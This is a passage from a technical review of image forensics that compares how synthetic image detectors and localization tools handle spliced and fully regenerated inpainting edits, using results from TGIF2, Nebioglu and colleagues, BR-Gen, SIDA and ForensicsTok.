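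The team ran eight existing localization tools without retraining them. The table gives the average F1 of the predicted masks for the six best.

| Localization tool | Spliced, object mask | Spliced, random mask | Regenerated, object mask | Regenerated, random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| TruFor | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| MMFusion | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
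| ImageForensicsOSN | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| ManTraNet | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| PSCC-Net | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Only three tools worked well on spliced edits, and none worked on regenerated ones. CAT-Net was the best on spliced edits but among the worst on regenerated ones. It detects differences in JPEG compression, which a decoder removes when it rewrites the whole frame. The scores cover only edited images, so they don't show how often a tool marks a region in an untouched photograph.

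JPEG compression can weaken the evidence even in spliced edits. In their earlier TGIF study, Mareen and colleagues tested CAT-Net and TruFor on spliced edits made with Stable Diffusion 2. After moderate compression, CAT-Net's F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.05 and TruFor's from 0.83 to 0.32.

By contrast, none of the 12 synthetic image detectors in the earlier study could detect spliced edits, but many did well on fully regenerated ones. Mareen and colleagues give no figures for the spliced edits. The table gives the AUROC of eight of the 17 detectors tested on TGIF2, using object masks.

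| Synthetic image detector | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL | FLUX.1, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85–0.88 |
| PatchCraft | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92–0.95 |
| SPAI | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.83–0.86 |
| RINE (trained on latent diffusion) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.67–0.78 |
| LGrad | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84–0.86 |
| GramNet | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.81–0.84 |
| UnivFD | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.58–0.69 |
| CNNSpot | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49–0.62 |

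Running a detector and a localization tool together would catch more edits than either alone, but it wouldn't distinguish fully regenerated edits from fully synthetic images. Both kinds of image get a high score from the detector and no useful mask from the localization tool.

### The drop on FLUX.1

FLUX.1 is newer than the other open models in TGIF2, and its edits are harder for many tools to detect. B-Free's AUROC fell from 1.00 on the older models to between 0.85 and 0.88 on FLUX.1, and RINE's fell further. In Mareen and colleagues' table, LGrad scored about the same on FLUX.1 as on the older models, and GramNet scored much higher on it than on SDXL, although they write that every detector's performance dropped.

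LGrad, GramNet and PatchCraft held up best on FLUX.1, but this may be partly because they rely on fine traces that compression destroys. In the earlier study, their AUROCs on Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL fell to between 0.48 and 0.67 after Mareen and colleagues applied moderate JPEG compression to both the real and the edited images. The photographs came from Flickr, presumably as JPEGs, so the detectors may also have been reacting to the photographs' original compression.

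The TGIF2 results for DIMD, a detector trained on latent diffusion images, are probably a copying error. They match the scores for another detector, DeFake, in every column. The earlier study reported an AUROC for DIMD of 1.00 on Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.94 on SDXL, far above the 0.62 and 0.61 in the newer table.

Localization tools also lost accuracy on spliced FLUX.1 edits. On object masks, TruFor's F1 fell from 0.83 for Stable Diffusion 2 to 0.73 for FLUX.1 [dev], a general-purpose version of the model. MMFusion's fell from 0.73 to 0.59, while CAT-Net's hardly changed, from 0.89 to 0.87. This fits CAT-Net's use of compression history, since the history of the surrounding photograph doesn't depend on which generator filled the masked area.

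Mareen and colleagues also found that enhancing a finished picture with AI weakens the evidence available to both kinds of tool, especially localization tools.

### Object bias

TGIF2 includes edits made with random rectangular masks, which help test whether a tool just marks whatever object stands out. On spliced FLUX.1 [dev] edits, TruFor's F1 fell from 0.73 with object masks to 0.58 with random ones, and MMFusion's fell from 0.59 to 0.45, but CAT-Net's rose from 0.87 to 0.92.

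Mareen and colleagues conclude that TruFor and MMFusion are probably biased towards objects. The bias seems to matter most when other evidence is weak. On Stable Diffusion 2, where TruFor does best, it scored slightly higher on random masks than on object masks, 0.87 against 0.83. On regenerated edits, where it detects little evidence of any kind, its F1 was 0.22 for objects and 0.08 for random rectangles. Marking a prominent object without evidence that it was edited would produce that sort of gap.

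The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The rectangles differ from the object masks in size and shape, and the generator filled the rectangles without a text prompt, so it may also have produced a different kind of content.

### Teaching a localization tool to read regenerated edits

Retrained forensic tools can find local edits even when the decoder has rewritten the whole image. After Mareen and colleagues retrained TruFor and MMFusion on TGIF2's regenerated edits, TruFor's average F1 over all the regenerated test subsets rose from 0.14 to 0.75, and MMFusion's from 0.13 to 0.74.

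The spectra measured by Mandelli and colleagues suggest why this is possible. Photographs passed through an autoencoder kept spectra much like the originals', apart from the added peaks. Images generated from text usually had more widely spread spectra, although SDXL Turbo was an exception. A regenerated edit contains both kinds of material, with the photograph passed through the autoencoder outside the mask and new content generated by the denoising network inside it. A retrained tool may be able to learn this subtler contrast.

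What it learns depends on the training masks, as TruFor's average F1 on regenerated edits shows.

| Training images for TruFor | Test: object masks | Test: random masks |
|---|---|---|
| Original training, no regenerated edits | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Regenerated edits with object masks | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Regenerated edits with random masks | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Both kinds of mask | 0.72 | 0.78 |

(The averages in the second row come from the scores for each generator, because the paper's printed averages for that version repeat those of the version trained on random masks.)

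Training TruFor only on edited objects partly taught it to detect objects rather than edits. In one example, Mareen and colleagues edited a random patch of background in a picture of someone holding a tennis racket. The edit visibly changed a sign, but this version of TruFor missed it and marked the untouched racket instead. The training data contained no edited rackets, so the bias was towards prominent objects in general. Adding random masks to the training data improved TruFor's scores on both object edits and random edits.

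The gains don't transfer well between generators. After training only on SDXL edits with object masks, TruFor scored 0.66 on the same kind of SDXL edit, 0.09 on Stable Diffusion 2 and no more than 0.19 on any version of FLUX.1. We would expect this if the tool had learned the traces left by one decoder and denoising network.

FLUX.1 edits were the easiest to localize after retraining on all the generators. TruFor scored between 0.76 and 0.87 on their object masks but only 0.49 on Stable Diffusion 2. This is the reverse of the pattern for spliced edits. Mareen and colleagues checked whether image quality explained the difference and found no clear link. Resolution might be worth testing, since the regenerated Stable Diffusion 2 pictures are 512 × 512 pixels, while those from the other models are up to 1,024 pixels long.

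### Matched images show what detectors read

TGIF2 shows that synthetic image detectors respond to regenerated edits, but not which part of the picture they respond to. Nebioglu and colleagues tested this more directly with 30,000 sets of three images, each containing an unedited photograph, a fully regenerated edit and a spliced version of the same edit. The two edits differ only in their backgrounds. All three images were saved as JPEGs by the same process, so format differences can't explain the results.

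The photographs show faces, streets, indoor scenes and other everyday subjects. Three latent diffusion models made the edits. Most edits are small, with a median mask of about 4% of the frame.

The study's main example is Corvi2023, the detector called DIMD in TGIF2. The study also includes extra versions of the images, made to separate the effect of new content from the effect of a rewritten background.

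| Image | New content? | Background rewritten by an autoencoder? | Share Corvi2023 called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited photograph | No | No | 1% |
| Photograph after an autoencoder round trip | No | Yes | 91% |
| Fully regenerated edit | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Regenerated edit with the original object put back | No | Yes | 88% |
| Spliced edit | Yes | No | 11% |
| Edit by a pixel-space model | Yes | No | 10% |

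Corvi2023 detected regenerated edits almost entirely from the background. Restoring the original background, which left the new content in place, lowered the share of images it labelled fake by 78 percentage points. Putting the original object back instead removed all the new content but lowered the share by only one point.

(Nebioglu and colleagues describe the correct answer for every row as "real", with a lower figure being better. That can't be right for the images with new content. For a spliced edit, 11% means that the detector missed 89% of the forgeries.)

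Precision can stay high even when a detector misses most spliced edits. On a test with equal numbers of real photographs and regenerated edits, Corvi2023 had a precision of 0.995 and a recall of 0.890. With spliced edits instead, precision was still 0.959, but recall fell to 0.114. Nearly all of the few images it labeled fake in the second test were fake, but these figures imply that only about 53% of the images it labeled real were real, compared with 90% in the first test.

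Most of the other detectors were also less accurate on spliced edits. DDA, designed to avoid dataset biases, fell from 97.6% accuracy on regenerated edits to 58.4% on spliced ones. Two commercial services fell from over 90% to about 55%, on samples of 1,000 images each. UnivFD stayed at 55% only because it had hardly worked on the regenerated edits. Corvi2023 and B-Free did similarly badly on spliced edits from ordinary editing software, so the result doesn't depend on how the researchers assembled their images.

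The round trip affected some detectors less than the headline figures suggest. SPAI classified 61% of round-trip photographs as fake, but its published precision and recall imply that it also misclassified about 42% of untouched photographs. For DDA, the corresponding figures are 94% and about 3%.

### Testing the background alone

Nebioglu and colleagues also tested detectors on the unedited background alone and on the edited region alone. Corvi2023 could recognise regenerated edits as fake without seeing any of the new content. It was right 94.9% of the time when given only the background, slightly more often than with the whole picture (94.2%).

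A much simpler program did nearly as well using only the background's power spectrum, which measures the amount of detail at each scale. It separated real photographs from regenerated edits with an AUROC of 0.941. For spliced edits, its AUROC was exactly 0.500 because the researchers had copied the background from the original photograph.

The neural detectors' results on spliced backgrounds are harder to explain. If the real and spliced images had identical backgrounds, a detector would give both the same score, and its accuracy on equal numbers of each would be exactly 50%. Corvi2023 scored 56.1%, and the published figures for other detectors range from 43.3% to 61.5%. Either the two samples weren't perfectly matched or small differences remained, possibly because some JPEG blocks straddle the edge of the mask. These deviations from 50% are small compared with the fall from 94.9%.

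Corvi2023 was about 75% accurate when given only the edited region, whether the edit was regenerated or spliced. One detector based on CLIP, a general vision and language network, was more accurate on the region alone (87%) than on whole regenerated images (66%). Spliced edits therefore contain local traces, but scoring the whole image at once can dilute them.

### One equation for both failures

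Nebioglu and colleagues split the difference between real and edited images into two terms:

$$D_{\text{total}} = D_{\text{background}} + D_{\text{region given background}}$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The background term measures how much the backgrounds of edited images differ from those of real photographs. The other term measures how much the edited regions differ from what a real photograph would contain, given the surroundings.

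Splicing a generated region into a photograph leaves no decoder traces in the background. It can also increase the mismatch between the region and its surroundings, because the region comes from a decoder and the surrounding pixels come from a camera. Synthetic image detectors seem to depend mainly on the background traces and localization tools on the mismatch, which would explain why detectors fail on spliced edits and localization tools fail on edits that regenerate the whole image.

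This also complicates Nebioglu and colleagues' claim that forensic methods based on sensor noise succeed on regenerated edits and fail on spliced ones. The claim may hold for tests of whether a whole picture matches a camera, since most of a spliced picture still does. But tools that look for regions that lack the camera's noise should do better on spliced edits than on regenerated ones, as TruFor did in TGIF2. Nebioglu and colleagues didn't test specialist localization tools.

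They use the total divergence to derive an upper limit on any detector's accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{D_{\text{total}}/8}$$

Splicing lowers this limit if the loss of the background term outweighs any increase in the other term. But the limit reaches 100% at a divergence of 2, and the divergence between collections of whole images may easily be higher, so the theorem doesn't show that spliced edits are undetectable.

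### B-Free and small edits

B-Free had the highest accuracy on spliced edits, at 81.1%, compared with 97.4% on regenerated ones. Its recall depended heavily on the size of the edit.

| Share of the frame edited | Regenerated edits B-Free detected | Spliced edits B-Free detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10–20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20–40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Over 40% | 100% | 99% |

In the smallest group, the generated regions are the same in both columns, so the 44-point gap must come from the background. As the edits get larger, the spliced versions contain more generated pixels and the gap almost disappears.

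B-Free flagged 51% of the small edits but only about 2% of real photographs, so it picks up some local evidence even when the edit is small. Nebioglu and colleagues describe the 51% as chance, but a detector that was guessing would flag about 51% of the real photographs too.

In the study, 153 people judged single images and identified 63.8% of regenerated edits and 56.2% of spliced ones. They called only 28.4% of real photographs edited, so they were still responding to something in the spliced images, although the paper treats 56.2% as close to guessing. Much of the difference between the two detection rates came from damage outside the mask in the regenerated images. When the mask was away from the most noticeable part of the picture, splicing lowered detection by 15.5 percentage points for photographs of faces but by only 0.6 points for indoor scenes.

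### Is the background signal a shortcut?

Nebioglu and colleagues call the background signal a shortcut. Whether that label is fair depends on whether the detector is meant to apply the pixel test or the scene test.

For the pixel test, the signal is legitimate evidence because the decoder generated the background of a fully regenerated edit. Most of the detectors in the study were designed to find fully synthetic images, for which traces across the whole frame are the right evidence. B-Free's training pairs real photographs with generated reconstructions of the same content, which trains it to detect the decoder's traces even when the scene stays the same. Unlike the accidental file-format clues in some benchmarks, the signal comes from the editing process itself, and it remained when every image went through the same JPEG process.

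The signal is unreliable for the scene test because spliced edits lack it, however misleading they are, while round-trip photographs carry it even though nothing meaningful in them has changed. Mandelli and colleagues warn that investigators could dismiss a genuine photograph of a crime as AI-generated because its pixels had passed through an autoencoder.

A "fake" label based on this signal indicates how the file was processed but gives little evidence of which of the three classes the image belongs to, since a round-trip photograph, a regenerated edit and a fully synthetic image can all receive it. Mandelli and colleagues show that a finer distinction is possible with a system that first separates untouched photographs from any image output by a generator, then uses a second detector to separate round-trip photographs from fully synthetic images. They left partly regenerated images to future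 work.

Training can only partly reduce a detector's reliance on the background. Nebioglu and colleagues trained EfficientNet, a standard image classifier, on regenerated edits. Its accuracy was 95.2% on other regenerated edits and 56.7% on spliced edits. Training on equal numbers of both gave 88.8% and 68.1%, but accuracy was only 57.8% on spliced edits from FLUX.1, which was not in the training data. None of their four networks exceeded 75.3% on spliced edits. These were general-purpose classifiers, so specialist designs that examine small areas separately might do better.

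### Inpainting without an autoencoder

RePaint, an older inpainting method, works directly on pixels, without an autoencoder, and leaves the background intact. Its edits can therefore be used to test how detectors respond to new content without decoder traces. Corvi2023 classified 10% of RePaint edits as fake, about the same share as for spliced edits.

This supports the autoencoder explanation, but less strongly than the matched images do. RePaint is a different generator that produces different content, and Corvi2023 was trained on latent diffusion images, so it might have missed RePaint's edits anyway. RePaint is also slow, taking about nine minutes for a 256 × 256 image on the researchers' hardware, and it usually needs a separate model for each kind of subject.

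Nebioglu and colleagues placed RePaint on a scale with three latent diffusion models, according to how much each one changed the background.

| Inpainting model | Change to the background | Corvi2023's accuracy on unspliced output |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2.41 | 95.1% |
| SDXL | 2.18 | 91.7% |
| FLUX.1 Fill | 1.63 | 88.2% |
| RePaint | 0 | 54.8% |

Accuracy rises with the amount of change, with a correlation of 0.99. With only four models, however, most of that correlation comes from the gap between RePaint and the other three. The order of the latent models still fits the drop on FLUX.1 in TGIF2. FLUX.1's code has 16 numbers at each grid position, compared with four for the older models, so it can preserve more of the original photograph and leaves fewer traces for a detector to find.

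The study's main gap is the lack of a matched test for commercial editors that redraw the whole picture in response to a written request. Nebioglu and colleagues expect these editors to leave strong background traces, but they couldn't run the test because the editors don't provide a mask.

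## How the size of the edited region affects detection

Small spliced edits give a detector little evidence, which is why B-Free missed about half of the smallest ones in the tests by Nebioglu and colleagues. Most detectors also shrink or crop a picture before analysing it, which can destroy some of that evidence.

### An edit covering 2% of a picture

Suppose an edit covers 2% of a 1,024 × 1,024 photograph. That is about 21,000 pixels, or a square 145 pixels wide, which is big enough for a face or a road sign. Many detectors use pretrained networks that take 224 × 224 pixel images as input. If the detector shrinks the photograph to that size, the edit is only about 32 pixels wide.

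A vision transformer, a common type of network for this task, divides its input into small squares called patches. With 14-pixel patches, a 224 × 224-pixel picture has 16 × 16 = 256 patches, and the edit has the area of about five patches. The edit's edges rarely line up with the grid, so it touches between 9 and 16 patches but completely fills only one to four.

A simple model shows how this weakens the evidence. Suppose the detector scores each patch for signs of generation, and the scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Generated patches score $\delta$ higher on average than camera patches. If the detector averages $N$ patches and a share $f$ of them is generated, then:

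$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\big(f\,\delta\,\sqrt{N/2}\big)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the separation between real and fake scores into a probability. The table uses 256 patches and $\delta = 0.2$, a value at which a single patch is very weak evidence.

| Share of the picture generated | 100% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

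Weak evidence adds up to near certainty when every patch contains it, but is almost useless when only five patches do. The model assumes patches are independent and count equally. A trained transformer could exceed these figures because it can learn to give suspicious patches more weight, but training only on real and fully synthetic images does little to encourage this.

### Resizing against cropping

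Shrinking a picture from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side merges about 21 pixels into each new one. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) explains that the standard method blurs the picture before discarding pixels, because fine detail would otherwise reappear as false patterns. At this scale, the blur removes patterns that repeat at intervals shorter than about nine original pixels. A decoder that enlarges its code by a factor of 8 probably leaves many traces that repeat every eight pixels or fewer, so resizing would erase them.

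Cropping keeps the original pixels but discards most of the picture. A 224-pixel crop covers only 4.8% of the example photograph. If the crop contains the whole edit, the edit fills 42% of the detector's input instead of 2%. But even when the edit is in the middle of the photograph, a randomly placed crop misses it completely about 79% of the time. A centre crop would catch that edit but miss one in a corner. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) describes ten-cropping, which takes crops from the centre and four corners and adds a mirror image of each. Together, the five positions cover only 24% of the photograph.

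A crop that misses a spliced edit contains only camera pixels, so no detector could identify it as tampered. Training on such a crop with a "tampered" label would teach the detector to treat untouched pixels as a sign of tampering. A crop from inside a large edit looks fully synthetic, which is a problem for three-class detectors such as the one by Gallina and colleagues. Cropping is easier when the edit regenerates the whole image, because the decoder leaves traces across the entire frame.

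Experiments on resizing and cropping disagree, and most of them use fully synthetic images, where every crop contains some evidence. *TextureCrop* (Konstantinidou, Koutlis and Papadopoulos, 2024) selected the most textured parts of high-resolution images, which improved AUROC by 6.1% over centre cropping and 15% over resizing. On a tampered photograph, though, this method could skip a smooth edited area such as a sky. When Li and colleagues compared resizing and cropping on six detectors, cropping consistently improved accuracy on real images but had mixed effects on fakes. They suggest that cropping can remove useful clues, such as artifacts at boundaries.

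*Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues, 2025) found resizing more reliable than a method that trains on crops, then averages the scores from five crops with the score from the resized picture. With one large network, ViT-L CLIP, resizing gave an AUROC of 0.921 and the crop-based method 0.884. With another, DINOv2, the two methods were practically equal. The test images had gone through simulated social media compression, which may have already destroyed much of the fine detail that cropping is meant to preserve.

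A detector can also combine a resized copy of the whole picture with full-resolution crops. *Attention to Detail* (2026) uses up to 16 crops, spread over a grid when the picture is large. Sixteen crops can cover 77% of a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image, but less than 7% of a 12-megapixel phone photograph.

### Testing detectors that never trained on edits

In *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors for fully synthetic images transfer to inpainting. They trained three pretrained networks, ResNet-50 CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, on the real and fully synthetic images of *AI-GenBench*, with no inpainted examples. ResNet-50 CLIP is an older convolutional design, and the other two are large vision transformers pretrained on unlabelled images. Each detector took a resized copy of the whole image as input and returned one score.

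The test set had 337,272 edited images and 30,620 real ones from three datasets: BR-Gen, TGIF and TGIF2. The number of edited images listed under TGIF2, 112,464, matches the combined size of six subsets described by Mareen and colleagues, which contain spliced and fully regenerated edits from the three versions of FLUX.1. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

| Test images | ResNet-50 CLIP | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
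|---|---|---|---|
| BR-Gen | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| TGIF, all edits | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| TGIF, regenerated by Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| TGIF, regenerated by SDXL | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| TGIF2, FLUX.1 edits | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| All datasets, masked inpainting | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| All datasets, full regeneration | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

On BR-Gen, both DINO models clearly beat the five earlier detectors that Pandolfini and colleagues list, which scored between 0.47 and 0.64. Across the pooled datasets, every detector performed close to chance when the mask covered less than 5% of the picture, and results improved substantially above 20%. DINOv3 matched its performance on fully synthetic images once the mask covered about 65% of the picture, while DINOv2 needed more than 80%. Pandolfini and colleagues conclude that these detectors work well when an edit covers over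 half of the picture and struggle when it covers less than a fifth.

Compression made little difference to DINOv3. On TGIF's regenerated Stable Diffusion 2 edits, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.93 at JPEG quality 60, while PatchCraft's fell from 0.98 to 0.60. DINOv3 was trained on resized and repeatedly compressed images, so it probably learned coarser clues that survive resizing and compression.

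### Size or generator?

The pooled results can't show how much of this pattern comes from mask size, because the generators have very different masks.

| Generator | Average mask (% of picture) | DINOv3 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LaMa, MAT, BrushNet, PowerPaint | 56.4 | 0.88–0.90 |
| SDXL | 36.9 | 0.83 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 9.8 | 0.67 |
| Adobe Firefly | 5.5 | 0.43 |
| FLUX.1, three versions | 5.5 | 0.41–0.45 |

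The large masks come from BR-Gen, which uses mostly older inpainters. Firefly and FLUX.1 appear only in TGIF and TGIF2, where Mareen and colleagues limited the box around each object to less than 512 × 512 pixels, a quarter of the area of a 1,024-pixel square. A low score for FLUX.1 could therefore mean that its edits are small, unusually convincing, or both. SDXL is the only generator in both BR-Gen and TGIF, but Pandolfini and colleagues don't report separate results for its large and small edits.

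The source photographs may also exaggerate the effect of size. DINOv3 scored 0.52 on FLUX.1 edits when they were compared with TGIF2's own real photographs, but its three FLUX.1 scores in the pooled data average 0.43. The edits were the same, so the detector must have given the added real photographs higher "fake" scores than TGIF2's. TGIF and TGIF2 use the same photographs, so the likely cause is BR-Gen's. If BR-Gen's photographs look more synthetic to DINOv3 even before editing, they would make its large edits easier to detect than TGIF's small ones, apart from any effect of size.

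The type of edit also affects detection. TGIF has four groups of nearly equal size, two regenerated and two spliced. If all four share the same real images, DINOv3's score of 0.69 on all of TGIF implies an average of about 0.44 on the spliced groups, compared with 0.94 on the regenerated ones. Both kinds of edit replaced the same small objects, so mask size can't explain the gap.

In the pooled data, however, masked inpainting appears easier to detect than full regeneration, at 0.71 against 0.60. The comparison mixes the type of edit with mask size and generator, which may explain the difference. BR-Gen's large edits make up about 62% of the masked group, while FLUX.1 edits make up 60% of the regenerated group. The same confusion appears in Pandolfini and colleagues' conclusion, which lists full regeneration both among the cases where detectors do well and among those where they get worse.

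FLUX.1 seems harder for these detectors regardless of mask size. B-Free scored at least 0.85 on regenerated FLUX.1 edits in the tests by Mareen and colleagues. If DINOv3 had scored 0.85 on the regenerated half of the FLUX.1 images and performed at chance on the spliced half, its overall score would have been about 0.68 instead of the actual 0.52.

### What BR-Gen adds

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zooming In on Fakes*, built BR-Gen because most datasets of local edits replace only objects. Its scene masks cover areas such as sky, ground, grass or walls, and its background masks cover everything except a chosen object. A language model rewrites the description of the masked area, for example from "the blue sky" to "the starry sky". SDXL, BrushNet and PowerPaint fill the area to match the new description, while the two GAN-based inpainters, LaMa and MAT, fill it without one. The dataset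 has 150,000 edited images made from 15,000 photographs.

All five inpainters use the same masks, so differences between their results can't come from mask size. Researchers can also compare small and large masks while keeping the mix of generators the same.

Existing tools struggled with large edits. Without retraining, the best detector that Cai and colleagues tested, FatFormer, found only 33% of BR-Gen's edits, and no localization tool had an IoU above 0.052. One reason may be that localization tools can mistake the surviving part of the photograph for the anomaly when most of the picture is new.

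The results changed greatly after training on BR-Gen. The table shows the percentage of edited images each detector found, by how much of the image was edited.

| Detector | Under 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 89.9 | 89.7 | 89.5 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| SparseViT | 91.7 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 90.6 | 90.4 |
| NPR | 88.2 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 90.6 |
| FatFormer | 92.0 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
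| NFA-ViT | 96.5 | 96.0 | 95.4 | 94.5 | 94.8 |

Edit size has little effect here. The localization tools TruFor and SparseViT get slightly worse as edits grow, while NPR and FatFormer, which judge the whole image, get slightly better. NFA-ViT, Cai and colleagues' own detector, uses differences in noise to find suspicious areas and spreads that evidence across the image before classifying it. This counters the dilution of evidence from small edits, and NFA-ViT's lead is largest on the smallest edits. The "under 20%" group is broad, so it could hide poor results on edits below 5%.

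The detectors had also trained on the same inpainters that made the test images. When Cai and colleagues trained FatFormer on GAN edits and tested it on diffusion edits, it found only 41% of them. When they trained it on diffusion edits and tested it on GAN edits, it found 73%. Switching between scene and background masks did less harm, and FatFormer found 80% to 85% of the edits. The other four detectors were also hurt more by a change of generator type than by a change of mask type.

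### Reporting results by size

A benchmark should report recall for several ranges of mask size, along with the number of images in each. Nebioglu and colleagues give most of this information. In their data, 51% of masks cover less than 5% of the image, 14% cover 5–10%, and the three larger groups have about 12% each. The detector B-Free found 65% of their spliced edits overall, but would have found about 73% if all five groups had contained the same number of images.

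A detection rate is less certain when it is based on fewer images. If a detector finds half of the edits in a group of 50 images, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, compared with 3 points for a group of 1,000.

Size groups need a clear definition. *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning* (2026) calls an edit large if it changes at least 50,000 pixels. That threshold is about 16% of a 640 × 480 picture but less than 5% of a 1,024-pixel square, where an edit of that size would fall in the smallest group used by Nebioglu and colleagues. Benchmarks should report both the share of the picture and the pixel count, because the share matters more for a detector that resizes its input and the count matters more for one that processes crops at full resolution.

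Separate results for each generator and type of edit would show whether size matters when those are held constant. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026), a study of human viewers, has a suitable design. It used FLUX.1 Fill to give each of 60 photographs small edits covering 5–10% of the picture and large ones covering 25–40%, then restored the original pixels outside the mask. A test of detectors would need a much larger set of images. The dataset in *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (Uluirmak and Kurban, 2026) is also useful because it includes backgrounds made with FLUX.1 [dev], and the pooled data lacked large masks from a recent generator. Uluirmak and Kurban have published the masks and the detectors' prediction for each image, so other researchers can sort the results by size.

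## How detectors reach a three-way verdict

A fully synthetic image carries a generator's traces everywhere, while a spliced edit carries them in one region. A three-way detector therefore needs evidence about the whole image and about its parts, and designs differ in how they combine the two. SIDA classifies the image first, then draws a mask if it classifies the image as tampered. ForensicsTok draws a mask first and derives the label from it. A detector from the University of Padova feeds the same features to a classifier and a separate mask branch. So-Fake-R1 compares two readings of the image before giving a verdict.

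### SIDA: classify, then draw

Huang and colleagues built SIDA on LISA, a multimodal model (a language model that accepts images as well as text) that can outline an object a user describes. Such models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The team added two special tokens, one for detection and one for segmentation, which means drawing a mask. SIDA then works in four steps:

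1. The model receives the image, resized to 1024 × 1024 pixels, and a written question asking whether it is real, fully synthetic or tampered.
2. The model's last layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, for the detection token. A small classifier called the detection head turns this vector into one of the three verdicts.
3. If the verdict is "tampered", the program takes the vector for the segmentation token and combines it with the detection vector.
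4. A decoder uses the result, together with features from a separate image encoder, to draw the mask.

SIDA is trained with three losses. The detection loss is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The mask loss combines a check of each pixel with a Dice loss, which measures how well the predicted and true regions overlap. Dice matters for small edits because an empty mask gets most pixels right but has a Dice loss close to the maximum. The third loss compares SIDA's written explanation with a reference description, and applies only in a later training stage that uses 3,000 images.

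GPT-4o wrote those descriptions, using a different prompt for each class. SIDA's verdict comes from the detection head, not the text, so a plausible explanation doesn't show what evidence the classifier used.

The combination in step 3 uses an attention layer, which compares a query with a set of vectors and averages the set, giving more weight to closer matches. Huang and colleagues use the detection vector as the query and the segmentation features as the set. Removing this layer lowered SIDA's accuracy from 93.5% to 90.3% and its mask IoU from 43.8% to 38.8%. Replacing it with fully connected layers gave an accuracy of 91.1% and a mask IoU of 38.9%.

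There are reasons to doubt Huang and colleagues' explanation that the gain comes from interaction between the two kinds of feature. The weights in an attention layer add up to 1, so if an image has only one segmentation token, its vector gets a weight of 1 whatever the query is, and the detection vector has no influence on the mask. The layer also comes after the detection head, so it can't change a verdict directly. It could have improved accuracy through training, because the mask loss also adjusts the shared model, or the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

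### What a wrong verdict does to the mask

SIDA draws a mask only after a "tampered" verdict. If the detection head calls an edited photograph real, the user gets no mask, even if the mask decoder would have found the edit. SIDA-7B misses 7.3% of SID-Set's tampered images, so at least that share get no mask. Some of the published failures have no mask. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to a shortage of training data and the subtlety of some edits, but a wrong verdict would also leave an image without a mask.

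It is unclear whether SIDA's average IoU of 43.8% counts tampered images that received no mask as zeros. If it covers only the 92.7% that received a mask, the average over all tampered images would be 0.927 × 43.8%, or 40.6%.

When a detector misclassifies an authentic photograph as tampered, it sends the photograph to the mask decoder. The user then sees a highlighted region alongside the verdict. The region may look like independent confirmation, but the decoder ran only because of the verdict.

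Running the decoder on every image would let a user see when the label and the mask disagree. For this to work, the decoder would also have to be trained to return an empty mask for an authentic photograph.

### ForensicsTok: a mask written as tokens

SIDA's language model passes a vector to a separate decoder, which has to work out the region's exact shape. *ForensicsTok* describes a more direct method, in which an 8-billion-parameter multimodal model writes the mask as a sequence of tokens. Each token stands for an entry in a codebook, a fixed list of codes learned in advance, and a small decoder turns the sequence into a mask. Because the model writes the mask as tokens, training can correct each token it chooses, as it would correct a wrong word in a sentence.

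The design also includes SparseViT, a small localization network whose weights stay fixed. It supplies forensic features to the large model's visual encoder at several stages.

On six datasets, most of them collections of conventional forgeries, the average IoU rose from 0.29 for a basic LISA design to 0.61 with the codebook, 0.64 after adding SparseViT's features, and 0.68 after a change to the training loss. That change, called smoothing, reduces the penalty for choosing a code similar to the correct one.

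The codebook clearly matters most, but the evidence for smoothing is mixed. In a separate test, the average F1 was 0.77 without smoothing, 0.78 with smoothing over the preferred number of codes, and 0.76 with smoothing over fewer or more codes.

The quality of the specialist network matters too. Replacing SparseViT with PSCC-Net or MVSS-Net gave an average IoU of 0.60 or 0.57, respectively, no better than the 0.61 that the codebook version achieved without any specialist.

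### Reading a label off a mask

ForensicsTok has no three-way classifier. To score it on SID-Set, the developers derived a label from each mask:

- An empty mask means "real".
- A mask covering the whole picture means "fully synthetic".
- Any other mask means "tampered".

The same rule produced the labels for four older localization networks, while SIDA gave its labels directly. The rule ensures that the label and the mask never contradict each other, but taken literally, it requires a perfect mask for two of the three classes.

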